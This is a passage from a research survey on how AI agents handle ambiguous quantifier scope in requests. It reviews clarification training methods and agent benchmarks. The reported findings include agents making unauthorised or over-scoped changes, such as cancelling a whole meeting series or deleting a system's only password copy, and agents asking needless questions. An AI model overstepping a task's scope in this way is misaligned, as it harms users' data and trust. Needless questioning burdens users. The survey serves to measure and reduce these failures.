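Some existing data has natural contrasts of this kind. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company finances. A question about the "net carrying amount of long-term debt" sounds precise but is ambiguous, because the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The question "How about 2018?" leaves almost everything out, but the earlier question makes it clear.

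Developers can also create pairs by editing. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called AmbigSQL by making clear database questions ambiguous and keeping both versions. After ordinary training on 100 conversations, a model chose correctly between asking and answering 97.2% of the time, but only 43.3% of its queries were right. The high score for choosing between asking and answering, after so few examples, may mean that the edits left a pattern that is easy to spot. The room examples use the same ambiguous wording in every situation, so the model has to rely on the situation instead.

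### Labels and disagreement

The best person to label a request is the one who had the goal. Developers can show someone a finished calendar and ask them to write the request that should produce it. Some contributors to QuanText worked in a similar way. Other people, who are shown the situation but not the goal, can then read the request and say what they would do.

Annotators will sometimes disagree. In Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, up to five people answered each question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) report in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that 42% of the questions in one part of the collection had more than one distinct answer. Some of these answers differ only in format, but others come from different understandings of the question. A majority vote would delete the less common understanding, so Zhang and colleagues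 keep every answer and treat each as what a different user wanted.

Disagreement can also come from mistakes. Berant and colleagues found implausible interpretations in AmbigQA, which adds readings to some of the questions in Natural Questions. They kept only the questions where Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the human annotators about whether the question was ambiguous. This filter removes some errors, but it could also remove real ambiguities that the model fails to detect, which is a serious drawback for studying scope ambiguity.

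For the room request, developers could ask each annotator which booking they would make and whether a reasonable user could have meant the other one. If seven of ten would book separate rooms and nearly all accept that a user might want a single room, the data should include both readings, with rough probabilities of 70% for separate rooms and 30% for a single room. But if the three who chose a single room missed an overlap in the calendar, their labels are mistakes.

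### Rewarding a model for listing the readings

Language models can often write a database query for either reading of an ambiguous question but have rarely given both. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* describes how Saparina and Lapata trained a model to give several readings. They started with Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, and prompted it to look for ambiguities, reason about them and then write up to five pairs, each with an interpretation in plain words and an answer, such as a query. The model writes the pairs one after another, so the readings it has already covered are in its context when it writes the next.

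The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a score determines which of them become more likely:

1. The model writes 16 responses to the same question.
2. A program runs the queries in each response and compares their results with those of the correct queries.
3. It matches the model's answers to the correct ones, using each answer at most once, and computes a reward.
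4. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. It skips questions on which all 16 do equally well, because they give the model nothing to learn from.

Let A be the set of correct answers and P the set of answers the model gives. The similarity sim(p, a) is 1 if two queries return the same result and 0 if they don't. For answers in ordinary language, it measures how many words they share. The reward depends on whether the question has several correct answers or one:

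- Ambiguous question: recall = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ sim(p, a)
- Clear question: precision = (1 ÷ |P|) × Σ sim(p, a)

The sums run over the matched pairs. Applied to the room request, with one shared room and three different rooms as the correct answers, the rewards would be:

| Answers the model gives | "Book a room for every interview" | "Book three rooms, a different one for each interview" |
|---|---|---|
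| One room | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |
| Three rooms | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Both | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Both, and three wrong readings | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |

Recall rewards the model for covering both readings, and precision penalizes it for inventing readings of a clear request. Extra readings carry no penalty when the request is ambiguous, as the last row shows.

The proportion of ambiguous questions in the training data affects whether a model earns more by giving one answer or several. The training part of AMBROSIA has 1,026 ambiguous questions and 2,380 clear ones. If each ambiguous question has two correct answers, a model that always gives one correct answer would earn an average reward of 0.85, while one that always gives two answers, including every correct one, would earn 0.65. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous questions until there were three for every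 clear one. The first strategy then earns 0.63 and the second 0.88, so a model gains by learning to give more than one answer. To earn the full reward of 1, it still has to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones.

Their experiments fit this calculation. With the rebalancing, the trained model found every correct query for 74.1% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions, compared with 9.2% without it. On a set of questions about short passages, repeating ambiguous examples also worked somewhat better than removing clear ones.

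### Results on AMBROSIA and AmbiQT

The trained model did far better on AMBROSIA than larger models that only had instructions:

| Model | Ambiguous: recall | Ambiguous: precision | Ambiguous: all readings found | Clear: recall | Clear: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 22.5% | 30.8% | 3.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, instructions only | 46.2% | 48.9% | 18.3% | 74.1% | 57.8% |
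| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 50.3% | 45.7% | 16.0% | 82.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy correct outputs | 68.5% | 75.6% | 58.8% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.1% | 88.7% | 74.7% |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, had no training on this dataset, so the comparison does not show that a small model understands ambiguity better in general. More reasoning was a poor substitute for training here. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of questions for which it found all readings from 8.4% to only 16.0%. Ten separate answers from the untrained Qwen3 4B never included every correct query, because the model kept producing the same reading.

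These results combine scope with AMBROSIA's two other kinds of ambiguity, so they don't show how well the model handles "each" and "every". If the 131 ambiguous test questions have the same mix as the full dataset, only about 51 concern scope, and the average could hide a weak result on those.

Saparina and Lapata then tested the model on AmbiQT, a set of database questions it had not trained on. It found all the readings for 49.1% of the questions, compared with 38.2% for the 235B model with instructions only. The version that had learned to copy correct outputs found them all for only 9.1%, so the model seems to have learned something more general from reinforcement learning. But AmbiQT's ambiguities are about which table or column the user means, or whether to use a ready-made total, so these results don't show whether the skill carries over to new scope questions.

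Training did not noticeably affect the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge. People judged that 91.7% of a sample of its AMBROSIA interpretations matched the queries paired with them. A version trained to give answers without interpretations found all the readings nearly as often, 71.8% of the time. The interpretations therefore mainly help the person who has to choose between the answers.

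### Judging a question by what happens next

Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between two replies. Someone comparing "I've booked Room 4" with "One room or three?" may prefer the first because it seems to complete the task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why models guess instead of asking, so they simulate the rest of the conversation before deciding which reply is better.

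Suppose there are two simulated users, one who wants a shared room and one who wants three separate rooms. Booking one room satisfies only the first. Asking "One room or three?" satisfies both if the model acts correctly on their replies, so the model learns to ask. Asking about the title of the calendar entry would leave the model guessing about the rooms, so it would satisfy only one user, the same number as booking directly. The method settles such ties in favour of the direct answer. If both users wanted separate rooms, booking three would also tie with asking, and the model would learn to book.

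Direct preference optimization then makes the preferred reply more probable and the other less probable. On AmbigQA, this training improved models that always asked a question. Llama 3 8B's answers scored 36.5 out of 100, compared with 31.5 before the training and 30.9 after training on ordinary preferences. Learning when to ask was harder. A Llama 2 model that could either ask or answer scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often but at random. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

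The method assumes that users know what they want and can say so when asked. It also gives each annotated answer equal weight, so a reading that one user in fifty intends counts as much as the usual one. An agent trained this way could ask about a meaning that hardly anyone intends.

Chen and colleagues use a similar approach in their method, ACT, but start from labels for whether the assistant should ask or answer. Each training example pairs a reply that makes the right choice with one that makes the wrong choice. The model also writes its own reply. If it makes the wrong choice, its reply becomes the bad example. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply counts as good only if the final answer is right.

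With 50 conversations from PACIFIC, ACT raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score for choosing between asking and answering to 82.2, from 69.0 with ordinary training. The score for its answers after a clarification question rose from 43.5 to 57.2. On AmbigSQL, ACT raised the share of correct queries from 21.9% to 43.6% with 50 conversations, but the two kinds of training performed almost equally with 250. Simulating the conversation to its end mainly helped the model use the user's reply. Without that step, the score for answers after a clarification question fell from 57.2 to 50.1.

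ACT relies on the assumption that whether a clarifying question is needed has an objective answer, which Chen and colleagues call their biggest limitation. For the room request, that label would have to change depending on the calendar, how serious a mistake would be and perhaps the user.

### Drawing out what a user wants

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to ask about preferences that the user hasn't mentioned. GPT-4 writes an ideal response to an invented person's request, using a description of that person. The model being trained doesn't have the description. It holds ten conversations with another model that plays the person, and the researchers keep the conversation that makes the ideal response most probable. The model then trains on its questions from that conversation and on a response it generates itself.

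After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on 72% of tasks. The test had no penalty for asking questions, and it assumed that people have settled preferences and will answer up to three questions about them. Those assumptions are reasonable for a pasta recipe, but someone who asks an agent to book a room may not want to answer three questions.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) includes the user's effort in the reward. It scores each reply by simulating the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The reward is a score for completing the task, plus another model's rating of how interactive the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. Across document editing, programming and mathematics, the trained models did 18.5% better on the tasks, in relative terms, than the best untrained alternative. In programming, the share of correct solutions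 rose only from 11% to 13%.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on 201 people, who wrote documents with an assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher and the work took 10.4% less time. This is better evidence than a simulated conversation, although writing a document invites more discussion than booking a room. The interactivity rating could also teach a model to keep talking when the user just wants the job done.

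### Putting a price on questions

Berant and colleagues give the model the cost of a question as part of its instructions. One model plays the user and another the assistant, which can answer, give several answers or ask. The reward is:

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. During training, α is 0, 2 or 20 and β is 0.1, 0.7 or 5, so the same question appears with different penalties for clarifying questions and for words. The model should ask when the penalty for questions is low, can list several answers when the penalty for words is low, and should guess when both are high.

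Training on the single conversation with the highest reward could teach a model to guess instead of asking. Suppose half the users want one shared room and half want three different rooms, and ignore the penalty for words. An assistant that guesses "one room" gets 100 with the first group and 0 with the second. If α is 20, an assistant that asks gets 80 with both, so the highest reward goes to a lucky guess. Berant and colleagues therefore average the reward over all the interpretations before choosing a conversation to train on. Guessing averages 50 and asking averages 80, so they choose a conversation in which the assistant asks. After one round of training, the average reward on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions was 2.0 with this step and −11.5 without it. On PACIFIC the difference was only about one point.

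The final model asked for clarification less often when the penalty for asking, α, was higher. On AmbigQA, it asked in 55% of conversations when α was 0 and in 18% when α was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had instructions but no such training, asked more often as the penalty rose. The trained model was less reliable at choosing which individual questions to ask about. When α went from 0 to 20, only about half of its changes in whether to ask on AmbigQA were correct.

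The simulated users cooperate by answering the assistant's question, and the researchers discard conversations in which the users ignore the assistant's answer. The assistant can ask only once, and the training treats every interpretation as equally likely. Somebody also has to set α and β, though Berant and colleagues suggest future systems could infer them from users' behaviour.

### Failures to expect

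Saparina and Lapata's model can produce more readings than a request needs. In the passage-based test, only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions matched the correct one. In one of their database examples, the request is for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, and the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model gives five interpretations, four of which have much the same meaning. Two of the queries apply the budget only to thrillers, but none of the descriptions makes this clear. The reward depends only on the queries, so an agent trained this way could offer a user two options that sound alike but do different things.

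In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a model instructed to be proactive sometimes asked needless questions. When Andukuri and colleagues trained their model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Training it on GPT-4's ideal responses taught it to make up facts about the person, because those responses used facts that had not come up in the conversation. The model did best when trained on its own responses, which used only what the person had said.

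Learned literalism, the idea that training teaches a model to do the least an instruction literally allows, is a conjecture. Suppose a training program accepts one or more customers as "some customers" and subtracts 0.01 from a reward of 1 for each email sent. The model gets 0.99 for sending one email and 0.80 for sending twenty, so it would learn to send one. Llama 3.1 similarly handed over a single gold ring, but its instructions gave it a reason to, so that case doesn't show that training causes the habit.

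The claim that simulated users answer too well is also partly conjecture. Andukuri and colleagues' success rate fell from 72% to 65% and 62% when other models played the user, so the skill depended somewhat on which model was answering. Those results don't show how much the rate would fall with people, and the CollabLLM study suggests that some gains carry over to them. Simulated users can also answer poorly. When Saparina and Lapata tried clarification questions, the simulated user sometimes left out plausible replies or settled on the same reading as the model.

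### A proposal for quantifiers in agent tasks

The following design combines parts of these methods, but its combination is untested.

The agent would practise on copies of calendars, folders and mailboxes, where mistakes do no harm. Each task would have a hidden goal, and a program would check the final state against it. The program has to check the goal rather than the request's logical formula, because booking one shared room satisfies the formula even when the user wanted three different rooms. For "some customers", the task writers would set a range that suits the purpose, such as 20 to 50 customers for a survey, so an agent that emailed only one would fail.

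In the first stage, the agent would list the readings and try each in its own copy. The program can merge readings that lead to the same final state, which removes repetitions. It can discourage other surplus readings by including precision, P, in the reward for ambiguous requests, while giving recall, R, more weight. One standard formula for this is F₂:

F₂ = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

Listing exactly the two correct readings of the room request scores 1. Listing both with three wrong ones scores 0.77, and listing only one scores 0.56. The agent would still score higher by covering both readings, but wrong ones would now lower its score. A second check could have another model carry out each description and then compare the results. This would catch descriptions like those in the film example.

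In the second stage, the agent would decide whether to act, ask or do something that suits both readings. Harm from wrongly including or omitting items would reduce the reward, as would the burden of any questions. Like Berant and colleagues' method, the program would average over possible goals before choosing which behaviour to train, but it would weight each goal by how often people have it. The same request should appear with high and low stakes so that the agent learns to consider how harmful a mistake would be.

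The simulated users should be less helpful than those in the experiments. Several models could play them, and some of their replies should be vague, mistaken or just "yes" to a question with two options. Replies from real users would show how common each problem is. The first trial could be small, since ACT improved a model with only 50 conversations, but it should keep some quantifiers and kinds of task out of the training and use them for testing. For example, an agent trained on "every" in calendar tasks could be tested on "each" in file tasks, to see whether it has learned about scope or only how to handle the tasks it practised.

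## Testing whether an agent acts on the right items

A model that picks the right reading of a request in a multiple-choice test may still book the wrong rooms. To find out, a developer has to give it a working copy of a calendar, let it act on the request, and check the calendar afterwards. Researchers have built many benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, that work like this, and most score whether the agent finishes the task.

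Such a score can hide guessing. Some tasks in *EgoUseBench* (2026) refer to an item on a website in words that could fit several. Reviewers examined 64 runs from three of the models that ended with the right item selected. In 55 of them, the agent chose while at least two items were still possible. An agent that guesses between two equally likely readings is right half the time, and a test that checks only the result gives it full credit for those runs.

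### Tests that remove information

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks that agents handled reasonably well and removed details from the instructions. This produced 285 variants from three existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Original tasks | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Using software tools and online services | 100 | 100 |
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated company | 13 | 85 |
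| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing code | 75 | 100 |

The method has three steps:

1. A language model picks out the details in an instruction and rates each one on two scales from 0 to 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the task, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover the missing value. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of a file the agent has to create might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file that it could find in a folder might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
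2. The model rewrites the instruction without one or two of the details.
3. Agents attempt the new version several times, and the researchers compare how the runs end.

The results of step 3 determine the label:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** some runs succeed, and the runs end in different ways.
- **Benign:** every run succeeds, so the agents can evidently work out the missing detail.
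- **New task:** every run fails the original checks in the same way, but a language model judges that the agents did what the shortened instruction says.

Pu and colleagues discard the new tasks. In one of their examples, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves "Find me all users", which makes sense as it stands. This filter removes some of the most interesting cases for research on quantifiers, because a person who types "all users" may well have a narrower group in mind.

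The researchers ran each variant three times without questions and three times with a simulated user. This was a language model that knew the original instruction and answered only questions about the missing details. On MCP-Atlas, the models completed this share of tasks in at least one of three runs:

| Model | Full instructions | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Question rate | Points gained per question |
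|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The last column is the improvement divided by the number of questions asked across all 300 runs. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions and gained 32 percentage points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 gained as much but asked far more often. The paper defines the question rate as the share of runs with a question, but it counts only 167 such runs for Sonnet 4.5, or 56% of 300. The 73% may instead be the share of tasks with a question in at least one of the three runs.

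The scores also depend on the mix of variants. Half of the MCP-Atlas variants are outcome-critical, and Opus 4.5 completed 14% of those without questions and 70% with questions. It completed 90% of the benign variants without asking anything.

Asking questions helped less on the other two benchmarks. In the office tasks, the models gained only 4 to 7 points. In code repair, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, but Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question there, yet its partial-progress score rose 7 points when it was allowed to ask. A change of that size can occur without any questions, so the small gains in the office tasks are weak evidence that asking helped.

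To study the cost of interrupting, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user and measured its partial progress on MCP-Atlas:

| What the prompt says about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, and to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
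| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The model adjusted its behaviour sensibly, but the extra questions added fewer and fewer points. From the first row to the second, 62 more questions added 6.6 points, about 0.11 each. From the second to the last, 80 more added 2.3 points, about 0.03 each. The experiment changed only the description of the user and did not measure how much of a real person's time or patience a question takes. An agent would need to know that to decide whether the last 80 questions were worth asking.

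How often models ask questions also varies with the test set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* took its tasks from LHAW and let three of the same models ask questions during office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, compared with 87%, 79% and 32% in LHAW.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real reports of software problems. GPT-4o shortened each report and played the user who knew the full version. When agents had to ask questions about the short reports, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 54%.

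In a second experiment, the agents received a mixture of full and shortened reports and could choose whether to ask:

| Model | Instruction about asking | Asked about a full report | Failed to ask about a short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May ask if anything is unclear | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Asking is critical to success | 93% | 6% |
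| Qwen 3 Coder | Either of these | 0% | 100% |

Llama asked a clarifying question almost every time and Qwen never did, yet both were right about whether to ask about half the time. A single accuracy figure would make them look alike, so a test should report needless and missed questions separately. Both models are now old, and the experiment counted only questions in the first three turns.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses one score to measure two kinds of mistake, asking needless questions and failing to ask necessary ones. Its tasks contain obstacles, such as missing or contradictory information, that an agent discovers only as it works. If P is the share of questions that address a real obstacle and R is the share of obstacles that the questions cover, the score is 2PR ÷ (P + R). Asking about everything lowers P and therefore the score. For example, an agent that asks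 ten questions to cover a task's only two obstacles has P = 0.2 and R = 1, which gives a score of 0.33.

### Tests of actions beyond the request

Other benchmarks check whether an agent changes things the user didn't ask it to change, which is a common complaint. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, counts 498 cases in which an agent went beyond the intended scope of its task and 81 in which an agent sought permission or input needlessly. However, people may be less inclined to report a needless question than an unwanted change.

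*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user authorised, and a program compares the agent's changes with that list. In one example, the user wants to cancel one occurrence of a repeating meeting, but the agent cancels the whole series.

The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs overall and in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, even though their instructions told them to ask when a request was ambiguous. Completion scores barely reflected the problem. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A rule requiring the agent to confirm its actions reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but lowered their completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

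On ambiguous tasks, the benchmark counts any change the agent makes before asking a question as a violation, even if the user could easily reverse it. This is stricter than weighing the burden of asking against the harm of a wrong guess would justify. Three people checked 13 of these tasks and agreed that a question was necessary in ten.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old versions of a project. They wrote 32 instructions for each task and kept everything else the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording. A program compared the state before and after each run, then checked the changes against a list of items the agent should change and a list of items it must leave alone.

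Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent broke at least one limit in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The paper's abstract gives the same range as a share of all runs, which would mean more violations. Vague descriptions of the target, such as "the old one", were the main reason agents changed the wrong thing. Wording that signalled high stakes did little to stop them from acting. These rates don't measure how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use, because only one of the 32 instructions for each task is fully explicit.

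*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether agents finish a task and whether they obey its limits. It has seven versions of each of its 48 tasks, one complete and six with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint. When the constraints were unclear or missing, the share of tasks finished fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that kept within the limits fell by 73 points. Agents are scored against limits that the instructions may never mention, so much of this fall reflects users leaving rules out rather than agents ignoring rules they know about.

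A test can also make the task too easy by stating the limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. In one scenario, a user wants a folder tidied, and the agent deletes the only copy of the passwords for a live system along with the rubbish. Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios when the prompt didn't state the limits and in none when it did. A test of scope should therefore leave out sentences like "Only book one room", except in its control tasks.

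The software around the model also matters, so a result from one program may not hold in another. In the study's larger set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which more often asks before continuing.

### Why these tests do not isolate scope

None of these benchmarks isolates quantifier scope. The task of cancelling one meeting or the whole series comes close, but its instruction is clear and it tests whether the agent obeys. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests agents that can consult a user. In one of its unclear requests, the user asks the agent to send a note but has two, "workout plan" and "workout motivation". The agent has to find out which note the user means, but does not have to decide whether to send everybody the same note or each person a different one.

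AM-Bench has a separate category for ambiguity, but one of its examples replaces a precise line count with "a suitable summary", which is vague rather than ambiguous. Pu and colleagues exclude requests with several valid interpretations. In the tests that do cover scope, models produce database queries (AMBROSIA) or formulas (Aruta and colleagues) rather than take actions.

Results on missing information may not carry over to scope. An agent told to "create the report" without a file name may notice that the name is missing. "Book a room for every interview" has no visible gap, and the agent can finish without an error on either reading. A result from LHAW suggests that the lack of a visible gap makes the problem harder to detect. Replacing details in the office tasks with vague phrases such as "the file" produced 173 outcome-critical variants, compared with 146 from deleting the details.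 LHAW found that vague phrases often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a deletion could make the gap easier to see.

### Building a test of scope

The existing benchmarks provide most of the parts for a test of scope. A developer could put them together like this:

1. **Choose the constructions.** Include requests with two quantifiers, such as "Book a room for every interview", and requests with a quantifier and a negation, such as "Don't delete all the logs". Test unstated domains ("all the invoices") and collective or distributive plurals ("Email the applicants") too, but score them separately, because an agent may handle one kind well and another badly.
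2. **Create paired environments.** Put the same request in situations that call for different actions. *AmbiK* (2025), a set of kitchen tasks for robots, illustrates the idea with "Pick up the cup", which is ambiguous when there are several cups but not when there is one. For the room request, the two calendars could be identical except for the interview times. Each reading must lead to a different result, or the test can't tell which one the agent followed.
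3. **Collect human judgments.** Show people the request and the situation, and ask what they would do and whether a reasonable user could have meant something else. Use people who did not write the tasks.
4. **Keep two groups of tasks.** In one, most people choose the same action. In the other, they are divided. Kamath and colleagues dropped sentences on which fewer than 75% of people agreed, but an agent test needs some of those to see whether the agent asks.
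5. **Run the agent.** Start every run from a fresh copy of the environment, with the tools the agent would have in normal use. Record its actions and questions.
6. **Compare the items it changed with those intended.** Use the state of the calendar or folder before and after the run, not the agent's own description of what it did.

Step 3 needs enough judges that an ambiguous request is unlikely to look clear by chance. If opinion is evenly divided between two readings, the chance that at least six of eight judges agree is 29%, so a 75% threshold would often mislabel the request as clear. With 20 judges, the chance that at least 15 agree is about 4%.

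The program that does the comparison in step 6 also needs testing. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes deliberately damaging each database beforehand to make sure that the scoring program noticed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) similarly adds unrequested changes to runs on two existing benchmarks to see whether they still pass. For the room test, a developer could add a fourth booking by hand and check that the score changes.

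### Scoring a run

Let I be the set of items the user intended and D the set of items the agent changed. Five measures cover the main ways a run can go wrong:

- **Over-application:** the share of D that is not in I.
- **Under-application:** the share of I that is not in D.
- **Harmful error:** whether the run contains a mistake that the developer classed as serious in advance, such as one that nobody can undo.
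- **Question rate:** the share of runs in which the agent asks the user at least one question.
- **Needless questions:** the share of questions that the agent could have answered itself, or whose answer would not change what it should do.

In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete "draft_old.docx", and it also deletes "final_proposal.docx". One of the two deletions is wrong, so over-application is 50%. Under-application is zero because the agent deleted the requested file. An agent that does nothing has no over-application but 100% under-application, so neither measure is enough by itself. Percentages can also hide the size of a mistake. If the user wants no logs deleted, over-application is 100% whether the agent deletes one log or ten, so the report should include the counts.

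To score needless questions, the developer has to record where each answer can be found. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, does this by distinguishing between details that an agent can infer from the user's history and details that only the user knows. Adding a stage for asking questions made the tested agents more successful, but it also increased the share of their questions that were unnecessary.

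The following invented run illustrates the measures. The user writes "Book a room for every interview". The interviews are at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00, and the calendar includes a note that the camera has to stay set up, so nearly all the judges would book one room for all three. Rooms 4 and 5 are free all morning, and Room 2 is free only at 10:00.

The agent asks whether to call the entries "Interview" or "Candidate meeting", although all the earlier entries are called "Interview". It then books Room 2 for the first interview, Room 4 for the second and Room 5 for the third.

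An item here is a booking of a particular room at a particular time. The user would accept all three interviews in Room 4 or all three in Room 5, so the program compares the agent's bookings with whichever of these two sets is closer. Each set has one booking in common with the agent's.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-application | 2 of the 3 bookings made were not intended | 67% |
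| Under-application | 2 of the 3 intended bookings are missing | 67% |
| Harmful error | The developer classed having to move the camera as serious | Yes |
| Asked a question | One question, about the title | Yes |
| Needless questions | Earlier entries answer the only question | 100% |

This run would pass a check that every interview has a room. The result also depends on what the developer counts. If the developer counted rooms instead of bookings, the result would be three rooms booked where the user wanted one, which is 67% over-application and no under-application. The developer should choose what to count before running the test.

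A different rule is needed for tasks where people disagree about what the instruction means. As in the training examples, the agent should ask for clarification when a mistake would be serious. Otherwise, it can choose a reading and state its assumption.

### How many tasks are enough

A test uses a sample of the requests an agent might receive, so its error rate is an estimate. For an error rate p on n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin is:

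1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With an error rate of 10% on 200 tasks:

1. 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200 = 0.00045
2. √0.00045 ≈ 0.021
3. 1.96 × 0.021 ≈ 0.042, or about 4 percentage points

If an agent makes errors on 10% of 200 tasks, its true error rate is plausibly anywhere from 6% to 14%, a margin of about 4 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks, or 800. Splitting the 200 tasks evenly between five constructions leaves 40 for each, and a 10% error rate on one construction has a margin of about 9 points.

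The formula doesn't work when a test finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Qu and colleagues used a better method, the Wilson interval, which gives a plausible error rate of up to 4.8% when there are no errors in 76 scenarios. This problem matters most for harmful errors, which should be rare. An agent that makes a harmful error in one of every 100 tasks, on average, has a 13% chance of making none in 200 tasks.

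Tasks are not independent if they are variations on the same idea. Suppose the 200 tasks consist of 40 basic situations with five versions each. If ρ measures how similar the results are within a situation, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4ρ). With ρ = 0.5, it rises from 4 points to about 7.

Shared templates can make a result much less certain. The 201 tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* come from 47 templates. Unauthorised changes were 30.3 points more common on ambiguous tasks than on the others. Treating every run as independent would give this difference a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Allowing for the shared templates, as the paper does, gives a plausible range of 9.7 to 53.1 points.

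Two agents are easier to compare when they do the same tasks. Suppose agent A fails 20 of 200 tasks and agent B fails 30. If they did separate sets of tasks, the difference of 5 points would have a margin of error of 6.5 points and could easily be luck. If they did the same tasks and both failed 16 of them, then A alone failed 4 and B alone failed 14. The margin of error is then about 4 points, so A is probably better.

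### Repeated runs, paraphrases and other languages

Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, so one run of each task is not enough. Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways to summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent gets right at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share it gets right every time. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task and the runs are independent, its pass@3 is 97% and its pass^3 is 34%.

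LHAW reports pass@3, which counts a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. That is reasonable for code repair, where a developer can try again, but it is a poor measure of safety when an agent deletes files, because a single failed attempt can lose a user's records. For such tasks, pass^k is better because it requires all k attempts to succeed. Repeated runs also don't replace new tasks, since three runs of 200 tasks still cover only 200 situations.

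Results from small tests can vary a lot between repetitions. With one model, Qu and colleagues measured an overstepping rate of 6.6% on their 76 scenarios in one repetition and 21.1% in another. On the 500 scenarios, three repetitions with a different model gave rates between 11.4% and 12.8%.

Clearer wording can also make agents more consistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents performed better over repeated runs when their instructions were rewritten to make the criteria for success explicit. A developer can run "Book a room for every interview" and "Book one room and use it for all three interviews" several times each, and compare how often the agent chooses the same number of rooms. If the number varies only for the first instruction, the ambiguity is a likely cause.

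Paraphrases show whether an agent has learned about scope or just reacts to a familiar sentence. Changing "Book a room for every interview" to "Reserve a room for every interview" should make no difference, but "For every interview, book a room" puts "every" first and may make people more likely to expect separate rooms. The developer therefore needs new human judgments for each paraphrase. A good agent's choices should change in the same cases as people's.

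Testers should vary the paraphrases, because an effect can depend on the examples. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of their scenarios at random, the effect of leaving out the stated limits fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

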